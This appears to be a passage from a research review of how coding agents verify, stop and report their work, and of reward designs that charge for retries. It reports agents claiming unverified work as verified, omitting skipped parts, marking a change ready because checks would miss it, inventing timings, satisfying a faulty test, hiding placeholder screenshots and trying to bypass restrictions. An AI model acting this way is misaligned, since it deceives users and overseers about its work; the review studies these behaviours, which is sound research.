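| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 30 | 16 | 35 |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 38 | 57 | 60 |

These percentages include some necessary steps. The count starts when the patch becomes correct, but the agent can't see the hidden tests, so it still has to check the patch itself. Luna's six steps include its own checks and the submission, which leaves little to cut, but Laguna's 57 steps are harder to justify.

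Luna spent 55% of its further steps on checks such as running tests, and 5% on changing the source code again. Still, 4% of its runs that had reached a correct patch ended with a wrong one. The rates Cim and colleagues report range from 1% to 8% across models and benchmarks. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) describes five especially clear cases in which an agent wrote a fix identical to the project developers' except for spacing, then overwrote it.

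Closed models also differ from one another. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, examined three issues that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved in all five runs. On one of them, Opus averaged 69.8 actions and 9.2 test runs, while Sol averaged 20.2 and 3.6. In the runs they illustrate, Opus ran a targeted test and then the full test suite, whereas Sol submitted after one targeted test passed.

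Part of this contrast may come from the settings, because Opus ran at high reasoning effort and Sol at medium. Raising Claude Opus 4.8 from low to extra-high effort increased its actions from 31.3 to 54.4 per run. It ran tests about as often, but the share of runs in which it reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. Because effort affects behavior this much, Yang and colleagues' results for models with thinking turned off may not reliably show how the same models behave with thinking on.

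Prompts can also distort such comparisons. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Opus used most of its late tool calls to run the project's test suite, while Gemini relied on its own tests until near the end. But the researchers prompted Claude models to aim for many tool calls, such as 50 or more, which may have encouraged extra testing.

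### Stopping too soon on harder work

SWE-bench Verified issues often need only a small change, and many agents get it right on their first edit. On longer tasks, the more common mistake is to stop while the work is still wrong. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, tested nine leading models, most of them closed, on 69 projects of 5 to 15 large requests each. The agent had two to four hours for each request and built on its own earlier code. Many requests came with public tests, but completion was judged by hidden checks.

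Only 12% of failed requests came within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of failures, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no failing check or missing feature. In another 26%, it named specific problems and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

When an agent reported completion without naming a problem, its work failed the hidden checks 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all requests. Some of that work may have met the new request but failed because of an earlier mistake, since most of the hidden checks also cover earlier behaviour. These reports were more informative for Claude Opus 5.5, whose work failed 26% of the time when it made one, compared with 43% overall.

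Zeng and colleagues found that agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. On a web-page layout task, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but sized floating elements incorrectly. The public tests included only two such cases, while the hidden tests included 22.

Longer sessions weren't more successful. When a model passed a request on one attempt and failed it on another, the two sessions usually took about the same time. They differed mainly in what the agent checked its work against. On a task to implement TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, a successful Claude Opus 5.5 run built an independent set of conformance tests and fixed the bugs they revealed. A failed Gemini 4 Argon run tested its code only against OpenSSL, a widely used TLS implementation.

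## What agents do and report when tests cannot be run

An agent that can't run the tests loses its usual signal for when to stop. Chen and colleagues used ImpasseBench, their benchmark of repair tasks with deliberately broken environments, to study what agents then do and report. They took 102 tasks from ten Python projects and injected twelve faults, one at a time. Eight models attempted the tasks with and without a tool for requesting human help, for a total of 19,371 runs.

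Each run lasts at most 80 steps. The agent can run shell commands, edit files and end the run with a completion command. That command includes a flag for whether the agent has verified its work and a field for explaining why not. The agent can therefore stop and honestly report that its work is unverified in any run, even if it has no tool for requesting help.

The faults call for different responses:

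- Six permanent barriers block the repair itself, for instance by making the source files read-only. The agent should report that it needs outside help.
- Three faults leave the agent able to edit the code but interfere with testing. The test files are unreadable, the Python environment is damaged, or the sandbox (the isolated computer the agent works on) stops responding after the agent has edited the source. The agent should keep its patch and mark it as unverified.
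- Two temporary faults clear after one or two failed calls, so the agent should retry.
- In the remaining condition, the reported bug is already gone. The agent should say so and leave the code alone.

For most faults, fixed rules identify the step at which the agent's tool output contains enough evidence of the problem. For unreadable tests, that evidence is a permission error plus either proof that another user owns the files or a refused attempt to change their permissions. For a lost sandbox, it is three failed calls in a row, because the temporary version of that fault clears after two. The rules can confirm that the evidence appeared in the tool output, but not that the model understood it.

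### When the agent can edit code but not test it

Without the help tool, agents marked their work as unverified in only 44% of the runs where a fault interfered with testing. The table gives each model's results. The first column of figures shows how often the model solved the same tasks with nothing broken, and the last shows how often it ran out of steps under the permanent barriers.

| Model | Solved with no fault (%) | Testing faults: marked unverified (%) | Testing faults: marked verified (%) | Testing faults: cut off (%) | Permanent barriers: cut off (%) |
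|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6 | 51.2 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6 | 60.4 | 35.4 | 4.2 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7 | 56.2 | 31.9 | 11.9 | 48.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8 | 16.2 | 49.6 | 34.2 | 90.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9 | 11.9 | 48.5 | 39.6 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0 | 45.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1 | 58.8 | 40.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

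The "marked verified" column is what remains after subtracting the other two endings. A few of those runs may have left the flag out, but the total number of verification claims that Chen and colleagues report implies that nearly all of them set it to true. (The agent is "cut off" when it uses all 80 steps or sends three messages in a row without using a tool.)

On average, agents reported their work as verified in about 45% of the runs with a testing fault. In some of these runs, they may not have known about the fault. For example, an agent that never opens the project's tests won't find out that they are unreadable. Agents had insufficient evidence of the fault in about 20% of the runs. Even if they claimed verification in all of those, that leaves about 25% of runs in which the agent had seen sufficient evidence of the fault and still reported its work as verified.

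The three faults produced very different results.

| Fault | Appropriate ending without the help tool (%) | With the help tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable tests | 12.1 | 14.8 |
| Damaged Python environment | 37.3 | 37.1 |
| Sandbox lost after an edit | 78.8 | 97.9 |

Without a sandbox, the agent can't run anything, and it usually says the patch is untested. If it has a sandbox but can't read the tests, it can still run the program and write its own tests. It then rarely marks the patch as unverified, probably because it counts its own checks as verification.

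Claiming verification without running the test suite isn't always dishonest. A developer who can't open the suite but has reproduced the bug, fixed it and watched it disappear has verified something. The benchmark counts any claim of verification here as wrong, whatever the agent checked, so 12.1% may understate how often agents reported their work fairly. But passing self-tests are weak evidence, as Cuadron and Gupta's silent misses show, and a user who reads "verified" will probably assume that the project's own tests passed.

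The help tool raised the overall rate of appropriate endings by 8.5 percentage points. About 7.5 of those points came from runs where the agent lost its sandbox, and the tool did little for agents that could still run something. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which counts a request for help as appropriate once the tool is available. The share of final reports that named the fault and cited evidence from the run rose by 14.7 points.

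### How good the untested patches are

The scoring described so far depends only on how the run ended, so an agent that marks an empty patch as unverified still gets credit. Chen and colleagues applied a stricter rule in a follow-up with Qwen3-Coder 30B on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent had to save a patch, mark it as unverified and name the fault. The researchers also ran the official tests on each final patch in a working environment.

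| Fault | Patch passes the official tests | Saved, marked unverified and fault named |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable tests | 48 of 102 | 39 of 102 |
| Damaged Python environment | 19 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Sandbox lost after an edit | 43 of 101 | 77 of 102 |

With nothing broken, the same model solved 50.3% of a somewhat larger set of 149 tasks. With unreadable tests, 47% of its patches were correct, and when the sandbox disappeared soon after the first edit, 43% were correct. These results agree with Lin and colleagues' finding that stopping agents from running a project's code hardly lowers their success rate. The 38% for the damaged environment is harder to compare because that condition excludes all tasks from Django, a large web framework.

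Losing the tests therefore harmed this model's reports more than its patches. When the tests were unreadable, it submitted a correct patch in nearly half the runs but told the user what it had been unable to check in only 38%.

### Whether the claims of verification are false

The summary of ImpasseBench describes agents that claim success their records don't support, but the detailed results can't establish how common this is. Across the main experiment, Chen and colleagues counted 5,674 claims of verification, including those from runs with no fault. Their audit supported 37, contradicted 17 and left the other 5,620 unresolved, so the share of false claims could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.35%.

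The follow-up gives a slightly better idea of how often such claims are supported. An AI assistant reviewed 74 of the 240 claims made under the testing faults or when the reported bug was already gone. It judged 56 supported, 2 contradicted and 16 ambiguous. The 74 were not a random sample, and no person independently checked the verdicts, so these figures only weakly suggest that most such claims are supported.

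The same kind of review also found unsupported claims in ordinary runs where nothing was broken, so a missing test suite can't have caused them. In 14 of 149 such runs, Qwen3-Coder 30B reported that it had verified its work although it had run no relevant check after its last change to the code.

A simpler experiment focuses on what agents tell the user, since any of the 20 models tested should be able to apply the fix. The user describes a billing report that drops the last day of the requested period, supplies the one-line fix, and asks the agent to run the test suite and confirm that everything passes. The suite can't run because it imports a package that doesn't exist. Some models reported that everything was verified without mentioning that the tests had never run.

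In a similar trap, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to add a dark theme to a web page and supply a screenshot for review, but the screenshot software was missing. Making a placeholder image is reasonable if the agent tells the user, but in 22 of 175 runs (13%), the model made one without telling the user.

### Barriers that only a person can remove

When the barriers were permanent, agents mostly went wrong by continuing for too long. Chen and colleagues found that sufficient evidence of the barrier appeared in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. The agents then made 39 more tool calls on average, and 33.5% of runs used up the whole budget. A few agents also tried to get around the restriction in ways the benchmark classes as unsafe, always after they had seen sufficient evidence of it.

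Some of the extra work was repetition. When the sandbox failed near the start of a run, 79% of Kimi K2.5's later calls were exact copies of earlier ones, compared with 6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Yet across the permanent barriers, Haiku ran out of steps even more often than Kimi. It kept sending new requests, but these may have been the same plan in different words.

The help tool made a much bigger difference here than under the testing faults. It cut the share of runs that reached a limit from 33.5% to 6.6%, with the largest reductions for Haiku and Kimi. The agent was also told to hand over infrastructure problems it couldn't resolve, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the tool and how much from that instruction.

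An easy way to ask for help can also make an agent give up too soon. Under the temporary sandbox fault, ten of 816 runs with the tool ended in a request for help and an empty patch, although the next call would have worked. Nine of the ten came from GPT-5.6 Terra. It gave up in nine of the 15 runs where the file editor was the first tool to fail, but carried on in every run where a shell command failed first.

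GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as judge, found that 99.7% of the requests for help fully specified what was blocking the agent, but only 64.3% fully described its progress, meaning what it had finished, what remained and what it had verified. Kimi did so in 37% of its requests. Without this information, the person taking over might not know whether a half-finished patch was already in place.

### Claims that depend on whether anyone will check

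An agent might claim success because it wrongly believes it has succeeded, or because it expects nobody to find out. One experiment with DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to separate these possibilities. The agent had to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. A script in the repository checked both requirements, but the project's automatic checks skipped the corresponding test. Any change the agent marked as ready would go through without human review. If the agent missed the target, it was supposed to undo its changes and leave the work as a draft.

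In one run, the model got under the limit by changing how the charts were coloured. It wrote in its reasoning that the automatic checks wouldn't catch this, and it marked the work as ready. The researchers restarted the run repeatedly from just before that decision. When they inserted a notice that the skipped test was active again, the false claims of success stopped. A notice that the test was still switched off had little effect, so the reminder alone doesn't explain the change.

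This is good evidence that the missing check influenced the model's decision in that run. But the original behaviour appeared in only 2 of 77 runs, and all the restarts continued just one of those two.

In another run, the timing script was unreliable and never showed a figure below 164 milliseconds. The model added up some rough estimates, arrived at 149 milliseconds, and marked the work as ready. When restarted from shortly before that decision, it marked the work as ready in 73 of 96 attempts (76%). When told that the test was active again, it did so in 55 of 57 (96%). It often reasoned that the automatic test could settle the matter.

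The two runs suggest that false claims of success can have different causes even within one model. In the first, the model knew it had broken a requirement and relied on nobody checking. In the second, it had convinced itself that the code was probably fast enough, and the prospect of a test did not deter it. Yet in 38 of 100 restarts of the second run, its description of the change included timings it had never measured.

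The reasoning before such statements usually contained no plan to mislead. The model would write that it was time to summarise its work, then produce a false summary. A monitor that checks the reasoning for signs of deception could therefore miss many of these statements.

### Stopping early on work that is hard to check

ImpasseBench uses tasks that are easy to check once the environment works. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes agents working on large, loosely specified projects that no program can easily grade. Greenblatt complains that the agents stop too early and say they have finished.

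Greenblatt describes a small research project in which he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and run some further tests. He told the model to work autonomously and thoroughly, but it often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its write-up. It tended to skip the harder parts, where it was more likely to make a visible mistake and where the result was hard to check with a program. Its final message would list everything it had done, which made the job look complete.

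If he then asked the model whether it had followed all the instructions, it immediately said that it hadn't. When an AI reviewer pointed out the same gap, the model was more likely to make excuses, such as calling the missing part future work or citing a time limit that didn't exist.

Opus 4.5 often stopped early, just before it filled its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. The problem was less severe in Opus 4.6, which had a window of a million tokens and tended to stop between 500,000 and 700,000. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded finishing sooner, perhaps through a penalty on length or because attempts that overran the window failed.

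All of this is one user's experience, mostly with two models that newer ones have since replaced. He says in the Redwood Research essay that his usage is unusual. He gives agents very difficult tasks, often outside ordinary software engineering, and leaves them to run for a long time without supervision. He expects the problems to be much rarer for someone who works closely with a model on typical programming tasks. The essay doesn't count how many projects went well, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

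Published replies to the essay supported parts of it and disputed its emphasis. One programmer reported that, several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke a test and then said the test had already been failing, almost always without checking. The programmer had also seen it move part of a large codebase to a new function and say the job was done while most of the code still used the old one.

Someone at an AI laboratory replied that they didn't dispute the observations but thought the good news had been left out. In this person's view, current models don't strategically hide their mistakes and will generally admit them when asked, which is better than many researchers once feared. Greenblatt largely agreed that models admit their mistakes when asked. Others thought that many of the faults came as much from limited capability as from bad motives, or compared them to the behaviour of employees who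 want to look competent.

### What might cause these habits

The work described so far suggests four explanations, which predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Habits carried over from training with cheap, automatic checks | When the tests are missing, agents look for any check they can still run and treat it as enough |
| Poor grading of training tasks that are hard to check | Agents skip or oversell the parts a grader would struggle to assess, and behave better when they expect a competent check |
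| General training to complete tasks | Agents keep trying when they can't succeed, unless they have an approved way to hand the task over |
| Lack of ability | Agents don't recognise the problem, and stronger models do better |

Lack of ability can't be the whole explanation. Across the eight models in ImpasseBench, the rank correlation between solving ordinary tasks and marking untestable work as unverified is only about 0.17. Qwen3-Coder 30B solved the fewest tasks but had the second-highest rate of marking its work as unverified. The test suite with the missing package is further evidence, since reporting that a command failed takes very little skill. A model that admits to unfinished work as soon as someone asks could presumably have reported it earlier.

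Weaker models may still have trouble putting the evidence together. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a monitor to Qwen3-Coder 30B's environment. After the model had seen, for example, a refused edit, proof that another user owned the file and a refused attempt to change its permissions, the monitor combined these observations in one message and supplied a partly completed request for help. Under the permanent barriers, requests for help rose from 16.3% of runs to 42.5%. The final success rate, measured after a script had removed the barrier and let the agent continue, rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

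The model evidently had the relevant facts but often failed to act on them until the message brought them together. But the message also prompted the model to reconsider how to proceed and made it easier to ask for help, so the gain doesn't reflect only how well the model understood the evidence.

Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training for completion. This explanation fits the finding that many agents stopped much sooner once the help tool gave them permission to hand the task over. It also fits the runs in which the reported bug was already gone. Agents named the mismatch and left the code unchanged in only 11% of those runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. In the dashboard experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept optimising after a notice that the project had been cancelled and nobody would keep their work.

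However, ImpasseBench compares already trained models and doesn't train any, so its explanation remains a conjecture. Both GPT-5.6 models had presumably also been trained extensively to complete tasks, yet neither ran out of steps under the permanent barriers. Training for completion also doesn't explain early stopping very well, because an agent that leaves out the hardest third of a project isn't overly driven to finish it, unless training taught it to make the work look complete.

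The Redwood Research essay gives a similar explanation. Greenblatt thinks the main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks whose graders can't reliably tell good work from work that looks good. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of complete reports and 80% of reports that omit the hardest part without saying so. If a third of attempts at that part fail visibly and the grader rejects them, an honest attempt is rewarded only 60% of the time. Training would then favour leaving the part out without saying so.

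His explanation accounts for which parts the models skipped, and the first dashboard run supports it, since the false claims stopped when the model expected a real test. The second run fits less well. Poor grading also doesn't easily explain how models behaved at the permanent barriers in ImpasseBench. Even a lenient grader has no obvious reason to reward 39 more tool calls after a refused edit, although a reward that ignores the number of steps wouldn't discourage them either.

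Agents rarely marked their work as unverified when the tests were unreadable but they could still run something. They usually did once they lost the sandbox and could run nothing. This contrast is the best evidence for habits learned from automatic checks, since a model would behave this way if it had learned to treat a successful run of some kind as the sign that it has finished. The same habit would fit with how long some agents keep checking when the tests do work. However, a careful human programmer might show a similar pattern by writing a replacement test and trusting the result.

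Another experiment with DeepSeek V4 Pro compared all-or-nothing scoring, which RLVR normally uses, with partial credit. The model had to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one of the six tests wrongly required the function to reject 7. The model could read the script that calculated its score. It was more than ten times as likely to write the wrong answer into its program when the script gave credit only if every test passed as when the script gave partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore encourage a model to satisfy a faulty check. The researchers changed the score the model expected, not its training, so the result doesn't show where this sensitivity came from. In a version with the same faulty test, a tool for asking the user a question reduced the behaviour from 12.2% of runs to 0.4%, much as the help tool did in ImpasseBench.

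These explanations can all be partly true, and stopping too late may have a different cause from stopping too early. To separate them, researchers would need to train copies of one model on different mixtures of tasks with exact checks and tasks with fallible graders, then compare how the copies behave when the tests are missing, which none of the studies here did.

Greenblatt's forecasts provide a weaker test of his explanation. In the Redwood Research essay, he gives a 70% chance that the problems he describes will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his own, and he is more confident of this for early stopping than for overselling. He thinks similar behaviour will very probably persist on work that even experts find hard to assess. If models of similar ability improve wherever developers have built better graders but not elsewhere, that would favour his explanation over a general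 lack of ability.

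## Training that limits or charges for retries

Free retries let a careless model earn as much as a careful one, so a developer who wants better first answers can make each retry cost something. Suppose a success is worth 1, every submission costs $c$, and the model keeps submitting until an oracle accepts its answer. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the first success takes $1/p$ tries on average. The expected reward is then

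$$1-\frac{c}{p}$$

Suppose a model can resubmit until it is correct, and its reward is 1 minus $c$ times the number of submissions. With $c=0$, a guesser that is right 30% of the time and a careful solver that is right 80% of the time both get a reward of 1. With $c=0.1$, the guesser needs about 3.3 submissions on average and gets 0.67, while the careful solver needs 1.25 and gets 0.875.

The derivative, $c/p^2$, is the rate at which the model's reward rises with its accuracy. At $c=0.1$, it is about 1.1 for the guesser, close to the 1 for a single scored submission, but only 0.16 for the careful solver. A charge of this size therefore discourages guessing but gives a fairly reliable model little incentive to become very reliable.

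Penalizing computation as well can cancel the effect. Suppose the penalty is $d$ per unit of computation, and a guess takes one unit while a careful attempt takes eight. Careful reasoning then earns a higher reward only if $(c+8d)/0.8<(c+d)/0.3$, so $d$ must be less than about a third of $c$. A developer who adds a steep length penalty to a retry penalty could end up rewarding guesses again.

### How a charge can teach a model to give up

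When $p$ is below $c$, the formula gives a negative value, so the model does best by submitting nothing. At $c=0.1$, retrying until success on a problem with a 5% success rate gives an average reward of −1.

A charge also limits how long the model should persist. The earlier model has a 60% chance of solving half its problems on each try and never solves the other half. After two failures, its chance of success on the next try drops to 8%, so with a charge of 0.1 it should stop. It then abandons solvable problems that make up 8% of the total. To follow this rule, the model has to estimate its own chances reasonably well.

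GRPO makes the problem worse. Suppose every try at a hard task fails, and seven of eight episodes use all eight tries while one stops after the first. With a penalty of 0.1 per try, the seven get a reward of −0.8 and the other gets −0.1. The episode that stopped early gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer in a group of eight. A smaller penalty doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks in proportion.

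Penalizing each try adds a useful signal on easier problems. If a model gets eight tries per episode without a penalty and each try has a 30% chance of success, about 62% of groups of eight episodes contain only successes, and those groups provide no training signal for GRPO. A penalty separates the episodes that succeeded immediately from those that needed several tries.

Training can keep this signal without rewarding the model for giving up by penalizing wrong attempts only on problems it eventually solves. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a team competition for university students, uses such a rule to break ties. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) explains that a team's penalty for each solved problem is the time it took plus 20 minutes for every earlier wrong submission. Wrong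 submissions on unsolved problems add no penalty. A guesser whose submissions are right 30% of the time would average about 47 minutes of added penalty per solved problem, while a careful solver who is right 80% of the time would average 5. The careful solver could therefore spend about 42 minutes longer on each solved problem and have the same total penalty.

### Caps, discounts and extra weight on the first try

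Developers can also limit the number of tries, reduce the reward for each later success, or give the first try extra weight. With a discount $\gamma$ per turn, a success on try $t$ earns $\gamma^{t-1}$, and retrying until success has an expected reward of $p/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. The table compares the expected rewards for three success rates, again assuming independent tries.

| Rule | $p=0.05$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=0.8$ |
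|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited free tries | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unlimited tries at 0.1 each | −1.00 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| At most three tries | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Unlimited tries, discount of 0.4 per turn | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Three tries, with 75% of the weight on the first | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| One try | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The discount and the first-try weighting give the careful solver nearly the same lead as a single scored submission does. Neither makes submitting nothing better than trying, because a failed try never lowers the reward below zero.

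Withholding feedback in some episodes is closely related to weighting the first try. Suppose three quarters of the episodes end after one submission and the rest allow three. The expected reward is the same as in the fifth row, provided the model can't predict beforehand which kind of episode it is in. If it can, it could learn to reason carefully only when it has one try.

### First-turn weighting in MusaCoder

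*MusaCoder*, one of the GPU-kernel papers mentioned earlier, gives extra weight to the first turn to prevent the weak first attempts and reliance on feedback that it expects from rewarding the last or best turn. Its reward, PrimeEcho, works as follows:

1. The model writes a kernel, which the checker compiles and runs on random inputs. A kernel scores −1 if it fails to run, passes no tests, or uses the PyTorch library's ready-made operations instead of doing the computation itself. One that passes a share $q$ of the tests scores $-0.5+0.5q$. A fully correct kernel scores 1, plus a bonus for speed.
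2. If the kernel fails, the model sees the errors and tries again, for up to three turns.
3. The training software combines the first score $s_1$ with the best score from any turn:

$$R=0.75\,s_1+0.25\max_k s_k+b$$

4. The bonus $b$ is largest for success on the first turn, smaller (or zero) for success on the second, and zero otherwise.
5. GRPO compares eight such episodes, but updates the model only on what it wrote in the first turn.

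Ignoring the bonuses, an episode earns 1 if the first kernel is right, −0.5 if the first kernel scores −1 but a later one is right, and −1 if every kernel scores −1. Fixing a first kernel that scored −1 therefore raises the reward by only 0.5, a quarter of the difference between −1 and 1.

Suppose two of eight episodes succeed immediately, three succeed after a repair and three fail throughout. PrimeEcho gives them advantages of about +1.67, −0.24 and −0.87. If the reward were just the best score, the repaired episodes would have the same advantage as the immediate successes, +0.77. Since the update covers only the first turn, training would reinforce the repaired episodes' three failed first kernels as strongly as the two correct ones. PrimeEcho makes those three kernels less probable, but penalizes them less than the kernels the model couldn't repair.

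The paper tested the parts of its method by removing them one at a time. The table shows the results for eight independent kernels per task.

| Training | Kernels that were correct (%) | Tasks with at least one correct kernel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.6 | 93.2 |
| Without PrimeEcho | 83.5 | 88.4 |
| Without the initial stage of single-turn training | 84.3 | 90.8 |
| Without extra practice on repairing failures | 83.2 | 88.6 |

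Removing PrimeEcho lowered accuracy by about five points, which supports the design. The drop is weaker evidence that the model would otherwise come to depend on feedback, so that claim is still mainly a rationale for the design. The ablation results don't identify the reward that replaced PrimeEcho or separate first attempts from repairs. Removing a filter for outdated training samples, which has nothing to do with retries, lowered accuracy even more, by 7.9 points.

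During the multi-turn stage, the average number of turns fell as the reward rose. The model may have relied less on feedback, or it may simply have become better at writing kernels.

*MusaCoder* comes closest to withholding feedback in its single-turn stage, where the model has to write each kernel without seeing any errors. This stage takes place before the multi-turn training instead of alternating with it. The paper suggests that without this stage, the model wastes feedback turns on basic formatting and compilation mistakes.

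*MusaCoder* acknowledges that updating only the first turn gives the model no direct training in repair from those episodes, however informative the errors are. It partly makes up for this with a buffer of problems on which all eight attempts failed. Late in training, it occasionally gives the model one of these problems together with a failed kernel and the resulting errors, and trains on the whole answer.

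In shorter runs that started from single-turn checkpoints, this practice helped an 8B model solve about 16% of the problems it had failed completely, and a 9B model 28%. The overall gains were small, at 2.8 and 1.2 points. The paper warns that using the buffer too early or too often could weaken first attempts.

### Discounted rewards in Kevin

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, had earlier trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to write GPU kernels over four turns. An incorrect kernel scores 0. A correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to PyTorch's version. Each turn then earns its own score plus a discounted share of the later ones:

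$$R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i$$

With $\gamma=0.4$, suppose the first kernel fails and the next three score 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. The failed kernel gets a reward of about 0.70 because it led to better ones. If it had scored 1.0 and the later scores were the same, its reward would have been about 1.70. The model therefore keeps its full incentive to get the first attempt right, but still gets some reward for a useful failure. Baronio and colleagues also considered giving every turn the best score in the episode, which would have given the first kernel 1.5 in both cases.

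They compared the resulting model with one trained on single turns, giving each a total of 128 kernels per task. "Solved" is the share of 100 tasks with at least one correct kernel. Speed is the fastest correct kernel's speed relative to PyTorch, averaged over the tasks.

| Training | 128 separate kernels: solved (%) | Speed | 16 conversations of eight turns: solved (%) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
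| None beyond the released model | 54 | 0.42 | 57 | 0.53 |
| Single turns | 73 | 0.70 | 82 | 0.85 |
| Four turns with discounting | 76 | 0.65 | 82 | 1.10 |

Training Kevin over several turns did little harm to its performance without feedback. Its best kernels were slightly slower than the single-turn model's, but it solved three more tasks. With feedback, it produced much faster code. These figures take the best of 128 kernels, so they don't show how often a single first kernel was correct.

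A steeper discount didn't reliably improve the first turn either. Baronio and colleagues tried discount factors ($\gamma$) of 0.4 and 0.8, each with two ways of combining the later scores. Training with the sum and $\gamma=0.4$ produced the most improvement over eight turns but weaker first-turn results. One would expect the opposite, because a smaller $\gamma$ makes each turn's reward depend more on its own score. They lacked the computing power for a fuller comparison, so chance may explain some of the difference.

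Baronio and colleagues' single-turn baseline shows how a strict limit on retries can hinder training. Many of its kernels needed only one small compilation fix but still received no reward, so training discouraged them along with kernels that were far from working. Its correct kernels tended to be slow, which the researchers attribute to the model favouring safe code over risky optimisations. Its reward stopped rising after about 50 training steps, while the multi-turn model's reward rose steadily.

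The single-turn model also gained less from extra attempts. As the researchers ran more parallel conversations, its best results levelled off while Kevin's kept improving, which they take as a sign that multi-turn training preserved more exploration. But RLEF's model seemed to write a narrower range of programs after multi-turn training, so allowing retries doesn't guarantee variety.

### Budgets for agents

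For a coding agent, a limit can apply to submissions, test runs or total steps. These limits create different incentives, because an agent allowed only one submission can still guess and check against its own tests any number of times.

A limit on steps can leave the agent with no submission at all. *SWE-Master* (2026), a method for training software-repair agents, reports that early in reinforcement learning the agent sometimes kept writing and changing unit tests until its budget ran out. The developers responded by submitting and scoring whatever patch existed at that point, with a penalty coefficient of 0.5 because the agent hadn't submitted it. If the coefficient halves the reward, a correct patch earns 1 when the agent submits it and 0.5 when the system does. Correct work still provides a training signal after the budget runs out, and further testing doesn't reduce the reward as long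 as the agent submits in time.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) limits an agent to 60 turns in training, mainly to save computation, and 150 in evaluation, to leave room for reading, verifying and submitting. Because submission is a separate command, an agent that has saved its patch can still run out of turns before submitting it. Training with 60 turns could also teach an agent to finish sooner than it needs to when it has 150.

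Training can also penalize the time an attempt takes. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to write machine-learning programs and measures how long each one runs. Most programs have ten minutes to finish, and a program that crashes, times out or produces an invalid file receives a reward of −10. If valid submissions score between 0 and 1, raising the risk of failure by five percentage points lowers the expected reward by at least 0.5, more than most improvements to the program could add. Such a penalty makes agents submit valid work more reliably, but it also discourages ambitious methods.

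Penalizing test runs would be riskier, since agents can stop testing even without a penalty. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trains a model to judge whether a program is correct, with tools for running it. When the reward depended only on the verdict, average tool use fell from 4.9 calls per attempt to less than one. About 85% of the training programs were wrong, so the model could earn a good reward by rejecting most of them without checking. Its training reward rose while its accuracy on other programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The developers then gave little reward for a correct rejection unless the model also supplied a working counterexample. A penalty for test runs would have strengthened the original incentive to skip them.

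### Submission limits in programming contests

Programming contests show how much a model's score depends on its access to the judge, although they limit that access during competition, not training. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, with no penalty for wrong submissions. Each problem has subtasks worth part of the marks.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a system called o1-ioi that competed under these rules in 2024. It generated 10,000 programs per problem and had to choose 50. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs on inputs the model had generated, then ranked them using the public tests, the generated tests and a learned scoring function.

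| Submissions per problem | How the system chose them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | At random | 156 |
| 50 | Grouping and ranking | 213 |
| 10,000 | No selection | 362 |

The threshold for a gold medal was about 360 points, so the system had generated enough good programs for gold but couldn't identify them. Unlimited checking by the contest judge scored 206 points more than random choice. The system's elaborate selection method recovered 57 of those points, and the other 149 came only with the judge.

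A later model, o3, scored 396 points with 50 submissions per problem. The researchers generated about 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 that the model had spent the most computation on. They didn't need the hand-designed selection method. They say this was partly because o3 tended to check its own work. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that tried every possibility. The second program was too slow to submit but simple enough to trust, so o3 could compare the two programs' outputs on small inputs.

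A mistake in the fast method will usually produce a mismatch, but both programs can be based on the same misreading of the problem. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that this behaviour emerged from reinforcement learning and doesn't mention any penalty for submissions. This is evidence that RLVR can teach a model to do some of the judge's work itself, though o3 also had more training and newer data than o1-ioi.

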